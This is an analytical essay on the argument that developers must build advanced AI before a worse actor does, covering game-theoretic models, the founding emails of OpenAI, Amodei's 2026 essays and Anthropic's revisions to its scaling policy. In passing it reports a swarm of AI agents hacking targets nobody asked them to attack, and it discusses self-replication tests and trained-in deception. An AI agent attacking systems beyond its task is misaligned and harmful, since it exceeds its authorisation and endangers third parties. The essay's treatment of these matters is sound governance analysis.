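*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the same point about countries. If a superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task) could defeat every foreign army, the few people who controlled it could also overpower their own government. A race would encourage them to work quickly and in secret, without the public oversight that made a democratic winner seem preferable. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia,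 but they doubt that the United States would still be a democracy after winning.

The better actor's program can also help the worse actor catch up. Katzke and Futerman note that Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project. Saunders warns that a competitor close behind the leader may have got that close by copying it, and so may not be able to overtake it.

When many developers are racing, each can say that its own effect on the pace is tiny. Glover answers this with a story about a hundred armed bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch. At first each bandit steals one plate of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes a single bean from every plate so that no bandit does any villager noticeable harm. The villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total. By the same reasoning,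 a developer that causes a tenth of the haste has caused a tenth of the harm from it, even if nobody could detect its contribution alone.

### Are there other options?

Saunders lists several things a country could try before racing. It could negotiate, which takes few resources compared with a race, even if it seems unlikely to work. It could attract the rival's best scientists, or compete over safety and reliability instead of raw capability. Governments have also used sabotage. The Allies sabotaged heavy water production in occupied Norway, and the Stuxnet computer worm was later used against Iran's nuclear program. Saunders does not recommend sabotage today and would leave it to governments facing a reckless rival.

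It is difficult to show that every alternative to building would fail, and people who already want to build have little reason to look hard for one that would work. A rival can also make the same argument. Both sides can sincerely believe that they are the more careful one, though at most one of them is right. Once both have programs, each faces a real competitor and can point to it as proof that someone will build anyway.

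### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose that if we abstain, the rival builds the dangerous thing with probability *p*, and otherwise nobody does. If we join, someone certainly builds it, and the rival is first with probability *q*. Let *R* be the expected harm if the rival is first, *U* the expected harm if we are, and *A* the harm added by haste. Joining is better when

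*pR* > *qR* + (1 − *q*)*U* + *A*

The left side is the expected harm if we stay out, and the right side is the expected harm if we join. In the examples below, the rival's version does 20 units of harm and haste adds 1.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *U* | Harm if we abstain | Harm if we join | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival very probably builds | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 18 | 16 | Join |
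| The rival is less likely to build | 0.7 | 0.4 | 10 | 14 | 15 | Stop |
| Pressure makes us less careful | 0.9 | 0.5 | 15 | 18 | 18.5 | Stop |
| There is no rival | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 11 | Stop |

When the rival is less likely to build, our chance of being first rises from 50% to 60%, but joining becomes the worse choice. There is now a 30% chance that nobody would build the thing if we stayed out, and joining eliminates that chance. With *U* at 10, joining makes sense only if the rival's chance of building is above 55%, even if we are certain to win.

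When pressure makes us less careful, we are still better than the rival, with an expected harm of 15 against the rival's 20. But the gap is now too small to make up for the haste and for the chance that the rival wins anyway. So the argument holds only if we are better than the rival by a large enough margin, and stay so under the pressure of the race.

The argument is strongest when the rival is certain to build the technology. In that case, joining is better if our chance of winning times the difference between *R* and *U* exceeds the harm from haste. This explains why people who make the argument so often call the technology inevitable.

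Katzke and Futerman give an example that fits the model. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will therefore build. But the example assumes that the United States will certainly be first. In the model, holding back becomes the better choice once China has more than about an 11% chance of getting there first anyway, even if haste does no harm.

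### What the model leaves out

The model treats joining as a single decision, but a country could join and later withdraw. Saunders therefore wants anyone who races to write down in advance when they would stop, for example if they gain a large lead or if either side's character changes. He also thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are too small to justify imposing a serious risk on other people, though ten times might be enough. In the model's case most favourable to joining, joining reduces the expected harm only from 18 to 16, and every number behind that result is a guess, often made by people who want to build.

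The model also includes only harm, though advanced AI could cure diseases and make people richer. Counting those benefits would lower *U*, possibly below zero. But a developer that expects to do more good than harm doesn't need the worse-actor argument, because it would have a reason to build even without a rival.

Adding up expected harm also hides differences in kind. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Someone who agrees with him would count human extinction as far more harmful than domination by any rival, and could refuse to join even if the rival were quite likely to build it. Williams's objection does not fit into the model, because the model counts the harm we do and the harm we fail to prevent as the same.

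The most serious omission is that our decision may change *p*, the rival's chance of building. In the first row, the harm is 18 if we abstain and 16 if we join, so joining is better. But if abstaining lowered the rival's chance of building from 90% to 70%, the harm from abstaining would fall to 14, and we should abstain.

### The academic dispute over racing to AGI

Leading AI developers have argued that if they don't build advanced AI, China will, and that this would be worse. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a program to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants.

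Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that safety research also needs time. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use unless a developer is in a position to stop when a model fails one. Katzke and Futerman add that racing risks war, because a country that believes its rival is about to gain the power to dominate it has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres first.

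Both papers use game theory to analyze whether a country should race. The table shows one country's payoff in each situation, where higher is better.

| Version | Both hold back | We race alone | The rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
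| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The case for racing is that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. By their numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

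The revised numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support their case much less. Racing alone is now as good as mutual restraint, and racing is still better than being left behind, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tell readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but this result depends only on how the outcomes are ranked. Their conclusion also requires that a country can influence whether its rival races.

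A July 2025 paper argues that a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too, and that agreements and deterrence can make racing less attractive. The paper takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because it considers this unrealistic. Supporters of racing can reply that this is the situation they fear. The paper also argues that no AGI race was under way at the time, citing low government investment and researchers who moved freely between laboratories and countries, but that evidence could go out of date quickly.

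In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (April 2026), Grace takes it for granted that people are building AI as fast as they can, but argues that this doesn't prove it is in their interest. She compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If the horses are full of soldiers, a city gains nothing by copying its neighbours. The comparison has a weakness, though, because an AI that escapes its developer's control could harm every country, including those that stayed out. Refusing to build AI therefore protects a country from this harm only if it leads others to refuse too.

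Supporters of racing also doubt that anyone could check whether a rival had kept an agreement to stop. Katzke and Futerman reply that the checks need not be perfect if both sides strongly prefer restraint, and that the huge data centres such a project needs are hard to hide. They admit that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

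## How AI developers have used the worse-actor argument since 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". That December the two men and several researchers announced OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public by Musk's lawsuit against Altman and by OpenAI's public replies.

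### Google as the worse actor

Altman didn't explain what was wrong with Google. Musk gave a reason in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and blamed its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He feared concentrated power more than carelessness. In an answer prepared for a magazine that March, Greg Brockman, another founder, similarly argued that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

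Musk also thought it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That is sensible for a company trying to survive, but in the worse-actor argument, overestimating a rival makes building the technology look more justified than it is, as it did for the Americans who feared a missile gap in the 1950s.

The founders planned several limits on OpenAI. It would be a nonprofit, its technology would belong to the world, and it would support all regulation. Altman wanted to separate the researchers' financial rewards from what they built, to reduce conflicts of interest. In November 2015 he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. But in these first exchanges nobody wrote down what OpenAI should do if Google fell behind or became more careful.

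One apparent limit, openness, was temporary from the start. Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI away openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, which didn't require sharing the science.

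### China, and the founders themselves

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power. Sutskever counted 600 specialized processors at OpenAI and estimated that one Google research group had about 100,000. On 13 July Brockman noted that he, Sutskever and Musk all thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

Eight days later Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed adding a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. OpenAI (2024) published these messages in a post to rebut Musk's lawsuit, so the company chose which ones to include.

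OpenAI's founders were already reconsidering the nonprofit before anyone brought up China. The threat from China became another argument for a change they wanted for financial reasons. It was also an odd argument for building faster, since China could only take from OpenAI what OpenAI had built.

That September the founders argued over who would control the for-profit. Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared this fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator. People who make the worse-actor argument seldom apply it to their own side. The two men also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions during the negotiation.

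In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google. Brockman's reply set the strictest limit on racing in the early correspondence. He wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI should make clear it would not risk destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He called this a "better red than dead" outlook. The physicist Arthur Compton had similarly judged Nazi rule preferable to the risk that an atomic bomb would end humanity. Brockman's limit applies only when a race is close, which is also when OpenAI would lose the most by keeping to it.

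Musk left OpenAI's board the next month. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could pay investors a capped profit. Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

### Less careful developers

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company gave research as its main reason for building AI. It argued that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence of danger would probably have to come from large models too. It did not say there that it had to build AI because less careful companies otherwise would. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, made the same case for research to the US Senate in *Jared Kaplan Statement*.

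Anthropic's reasoning is closer to threat assessment than to the worse-actor argument. The company said it needed to have dangerous AI systems to learn how to protect people from them. Its secondary concern was that competitive races could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy AI systems.

A laboratory that needs large models only for research has no obvious need to lead the field or sell anything. The limits Anthropic set for itself in 2023 partly reflected this. It generally did not publish work that made AI more capable. It had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

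By January 2026 the worse-actor argument was explicit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, calls the company's strategy a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it "to developers less focused on safety". It refers readers to the 2023 post for this view, although that post relied mostly on the need for research access. It also calls commercial success central to the company's mission, because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

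### Authoritarian states

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, writes that in the two years before August 2024, the industry's public message shifted from benefits for all humanity increasingly toward beating China. Altman, for example, warned in a newspaper article that if China took the lead, it would force companies to share user data and use AI to spy on its own citizens or build cyberweapons. Werner notes that Altman used "we" to mean both himself and the United States.

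Werner believes some of these executives are sincere, and agrees with them that rivals should not gain the advantage in such a powerful technology. But she thinks competition with China was almost the only argument for government spending that still won support from both American parties. The industry did not always act in line with its warnings. Meta was giving away the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of models at or near the frontier, and Werner points out that Chinese developers could build on them.

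In a December 2024 post, OpenAI called it critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. It also described itself as the leading AI laboratory and told Musk to compete in the marketplace instead of suing. Nine years earlier, its founders had seen a private competitor as the danger. This one statement, made during a lawsuit, suggests that the foreign threat had largely replaced the domestic one in OpenAI's public justification.

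Anthropic added the foreign threat to its older reasons for developing AI. In January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This limit applies mainly to governments, and a company can enforce it only by deciding what to sell them.

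Anthropic still needs its older argument that it is more careful than its American competitors. If it closed tomorrow, most of its customers and staff would probably go to OpenAI and Google, not to an authoritarian state. The danger from authoritarian states is therefore a reason for democracies not to all stop developing AI, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular should exist.

| Date | Developer | Threat | Limits | End condition |
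|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI | Google building AI first | Nonprofit; support for regulation; board consent for dangerous releases | None stated |
| 2017–18 | OpenAI | DeepMind, China, control by one founder | No down-to-the-wire race | None stated |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | AI that nobody can control; races between companies or nations | Little publication of capabilities work; planned safety thresholds | Evidence that the safety problem is unsolvable |
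| December 2024 | OpenAI | Loss of American leadership | None in the statement | None stated |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | Less careful developers; autocracies | Democracies should not use AI as autocracies do | None in the passages above |
| September–November 2026 | Anthropic | Authoritarian states; careless development | A slower pace; outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible |

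### Amodei's two essays of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei says Anthropic has tried to avoid two mistakes. He says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast would be reckless. He calls Anthropic's course between them a middle way.

He now thought the course had to include slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been getting better at building the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to control it. An incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face also alarmed him. A swarm of agents had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

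Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria, but thinks an extra year or two would be worth much more now. He proposed that developers let in outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on a common pace, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. If companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, and he thought the United States could keep its lead.

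Amodei makes a much weaker use of the foreign threat than is usual. He treats the American lead as something developers can partly use for safety, so the rival limits how far they can slow down but doesn't force them to go as fast as possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had also written in 2024 that a healthy lead could be used for extra safety work, but he used this to argue for racing to stay ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner assumes a government that wins would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that in the current US administration.

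In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by "race to the top" he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He rejected a common reading of Anthropic's strategy, that it means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

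Yet in the same essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is an argument for building AI before an unsafe developer does. The two statements are consistent if the first is about competing companies and the second about hostile states, but readers can easily confuse them. The second also sets no clear endpoint, because developers in democracies have already built powerful AI and it isn't obvious which later system would count as being first.

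Amodei also concedes that Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works when Anthropic is behind, though less powerfully. So he accepts that his strategy has the drawback its critics complain about. Whether leading is worth it depends on how much extra influence Anthropic gains and how much time everyone loses, and he doesn't estimate either when he describes the tension.

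### Could anyone check that Anthropic would stop?

Amodei believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This end condition is in one respect better than the one President Truman gave for the hydrogen bomb, because it doesn't depend on an agreement with the rival. Anthropic would apparently stop even if an authoritarian state kept going. Under the worse-actor argument alone, Anthropic should continue as long as its own AI seemed likely to do less harm than the rival's.

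But nobody outside the company could tell when the condition had been met. Intelligence officers could visit the German laboratories that Rotblat's condition concerned, whereas Amodei's concerns what Anthropic's leaders believe. His sentence doesn't specify whose belief counts, what evidence would change it, or whether the company would stop only training new models or also selling existing ones. It also makes continuing easy to justify, because someone can believe that safe AI is possible, given enough time and care, and still doubt that this company will achieve it at this speed.

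In 2023 Anthropic had taken the opposite position on the burden of proof. It described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, and concluded that "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems" in that case. It would instead try to prove the danger and warn others. If the problem was only nearly that hard, the answer might be to halt progress while safety research caught up. The company promised to act as though it might be in one of these scenarios unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Amodei has not withdrawn that promise, but according to his November sentence, the company will continue until it is convinced that safety is impossible.

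Even the 2023 version had no numbers or dates, and Anthropic warned in it that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful AI existed. Evidence that arrives so late is a poor basis for deciding when to stop.

A checkable condition would have to describe something outsiders can observe. For example, a company might promise to train nothing larger if independent testers, by a fixed date, could not reliably find deceptive behaviour that someone had deliberately trained into a model. The cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could tell whether the company had kept its word. Saunders wants anyone who races to write down a stopping point of this kind. Anthropic's safety framework comes closer to this than Amodei's sentence because it ties particular safeguards to particular abilities, but the company can revise it.

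### Critics and the company's replies

Critics objected early that Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders. In spring 2023, Matuschak (2023), in *Anthropic*, recorded a comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong. Habryka summarized the plan as "we are the good guys" who will have a seat at the table when AI becomes dangerous. He did not think the plan was doomed, but he wrote that without trust in the leadership, Anthropic was just another player in an arms race. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* complains that people have stopped judging the company by its original justification, even though it has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards commercial products.

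In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei means what he says. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion market, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks the proposals in the September essay all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

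Amodei replied to this kind of criticism in November. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supported the strategy despite many mistakes. In the same essay, he announced a delay in training the company's next model. Sacrifices like these are good evidence of sincerity, which Karpf had already conceded, but they don't address his complaint about who decides. Amodei's call for legislation addresses it better, since a law would bind Anthropic too, though Karpf expects the company to favour laws that suit it.

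Amodei also makes the broader claim that Anthropic could make AI less risky overall than it would be if the company did not exist. This can't be settled from the record, because no one knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without competition from Anthropic.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the bargain is bad. He argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, induces others to compete on both, and he considers Anthropic's own standard of safety woefully inadequate. He says Amodei admits to racing, which somewhat overstates what Amodei said. The objection still seems strong, because Amodei accepts that a company can influence others from second place. The two largely agree on China. Mowshowitz says the United States has other ways to slow China down, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

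### How far the comparison with weapons programs holds

The most obvious similarity is that the rival changed. American officials first cited Germany and Japan, then the Soviet Union, while OpenAI first cited Google, then China. OpenAI originally feared that one company would control advanced AI. By 2024 several companies were competing closely, which weakened that concern, but OpenAI was larger than ever and had a new reason to continue. It had also helped create the competition, since former members had started both Anthropic and xAI. Sagan describes a similar chain reaction among nuclear states.

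OpenAI also resembles the weapons programs in how it grew. Altman first imagined a group of seven to ten people. By July 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees, and six months later Brockman hoped for 900 by the end of 2020. Every new employee and investor would lose if the company decided that its work was done. Leaders of the atomic bomb project had the same difficulty when they worried about explaining $2 billion in spending to Congress.

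Unlike chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, AI has enormous civilian uses. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mustard gas offered no comparable benefit. Stopping AI development would therefore mean giving up large potential benefits, even if there were no rival. A developer that can no longer justify its work as protection against a worse actor can still have an honest reason to continue.

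Revenue makes drift harder to detect. An AI company easily passes the test of whether anyone would start it again today, because investors would do so for the profits alone. A better test for a company is whether its protective rationale still justifies the risks it imposes on people who did not invest. Revenue also spares a company the annual budget review that government programs face, in which a budget director can ask what a program is for, as Maurice Stans did about American gas and germ weapons in 1959.

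Much more of the argument about AI is public than was the case in any of the weapons programs. Critics answered both of Amodei's essays within days, while Groves kept most atomic scientists from learning that officials had discussed Japanese targets. The difference is smaller for the founding years, because Altman's email about Google became public only years later. Rendall and colleagues find less secrecy and fewer technology controls in AI today than in the nuclear arms race, but warn that racing would encourage secrecy.

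The rivals also exist, unlike most of the Soviet missiles that American officials feared, and anyone can test the AI models that Google and China have put on the market. But a capable rival is not necessarily reckless, and might not go just as fast if others slowed down. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that it is. They add that the United States government has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race, and that China may start racing if it comes to believe the story.

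## The limits AI developers set on development, and their revisions

A company that says it is building AI to keep a careless rival from building it first has to be more careful than that rival, or its argument fails. Developers usually set out their precautions in a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards they will have before they train or release more capable models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard depend on what rival developers do. A company with such a clause can cite its rivals to justify taking fewer precautions as well as to justify building the technology.

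### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) modelled its scheme on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous germs. Each AI safety level, or ASL, matched a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. Anthropic rated its models at the time as ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

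Anthropic promised to test its models every time their effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective computing power before a model reached the level of capability that seriously worried it. If a model triggered the warning and the security required for the next level was not ready, Anthropic would stop training until it was. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

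Anthropic allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, when AI would help with the defence. It could then imagine loosening its rules substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible. A footnote added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

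### The exception widens

A year later, the exception no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer were to "pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this created a serious risk for the world. The reason given was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

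The reason for loosening the rules changed along with the trigger. In 2023 Anthropic would have loosened them for a defensive purpose, so that AI could help stop the bad actor. In 2024 it might loosen them because keeping them would make little difference, an excuse it had rejected a year earlier. Glover's bandits, who each took a single bean from every plate, could have made the same excuse.

Anthropic also loosened some limits for reasons that had nothing to do with rivals. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, because it now considered the promise needlessly complex. On 14 May it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through tricks that defeat the safeguards than through theft.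 It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time that same month. Its reasoning may well be right, but a company has the strongest motive to find fault with its own rules just before they start to burden it.

Anthropic retained its main promise through these revisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

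### The rewrite of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company's own commitments include keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, which were already in place. Stricter safeguards, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

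The company's reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who held back alone would lose. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The same words are in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic listed as current on a page it last updated on 2 December.

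Anthropic therefore based its decision to give up the pause on a forecast of how its rivals would behave. Williams and Freund point out that the company used to start with strict safeguards, which the 2024 clause let it lower if others were careless, but now starts with weaker ones and promises to raise them only if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's leaders published their reasons for the change, so it was much closer to an honest revision than the unexamined continuation of the atomic bomb project in late 1944. The board of directors had to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission. But the directors were also responsible for the business that would have had to stop. The company changed the limit before it reached the levels where keeping it would have been hardest.

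### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three scenarios in which the company's obligations depend on its competitors:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
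| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

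The table does not cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the worse-actor argument is usually about. If Anthropic goes ahead in that case mainly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the trust must also explicitly approve the decision. In April 2026 the company clarified that it might pause even outside the three scenarios, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

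Both promises to delay apply only once someone has a highly capable model, or will soon have one. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The company revised this definition in April and again in July, each time changing when the promises would apply. In July it clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but concedes that this has been hard to define.

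The second scenario fits the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, since Anthropic would hold back if its rivals did. But if every developer waits for strong evidence that all the others are careful before holding back, none may ever provide that evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

### The dispute over dropping the pause

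Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a post. As Williams and Freund summarize it, he stressed how much work the ASL-3 safeguards had taken, said that the highest standard of security was not yet possible, and thought sufficient regulation unlikely. He called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new version. But Anthropic had made the commitment explicitly in its 2023 policy, writing that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements.

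Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

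This uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case for getting others to act, but it is a poor reason for the company to drop a limit on itself, since it says it assumed the worst in unclear cases and applied the safeguards. Its argument about the difficulty of meeting the limit is more persuasive. RAND, the research institute, had concluded that no company could yet protect its models against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require government help. A promise to pause until such protection exists could mean pausing for years.

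The old rule also gave Anthropic an incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would have required the company to pay for expensive safeguards or stop. Under the new policy, it can call a model dangerous and still release it. This makes it easier for the company to report honestly, but it also makes the report less likely to change anything.

Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research centre GovAI, compare three choices for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant falling behind. It could also have kept the promise but used the exception when the time came, which would have encouraged it to play down its own contribution to the risk. They prefer the third choice, which was to drop the promise and explain why.

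Williams and Freund also take the objections seriously. The old commitment made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release won't have the same effect. Some people had believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, so they now have less reason to trust its new promises. Other companies, many of which had copied the policy, could cite the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund add that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

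Another objection is that Anthropic grades itself. The new policy requires it to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on risk, but requires outsiders to review the reports only in narrow circumstances. For example, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. In October it announced that an automated system had achieved this, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result, though the goal was specific enough for an outsider with access to check.

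Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of Anthropic's rewrite and became more positive as they studied it, particularly because they think the published safety goals and risk reports make the company more transparent. They also welcome that the reports cover models Anthropic uses only internally. They think the rewrite's overall effect depends on what Anthropic does next and how other companies respond. They were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the commitment to pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out. If they were right, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to, but its earlier promise had also been weaker than many people believed.

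### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

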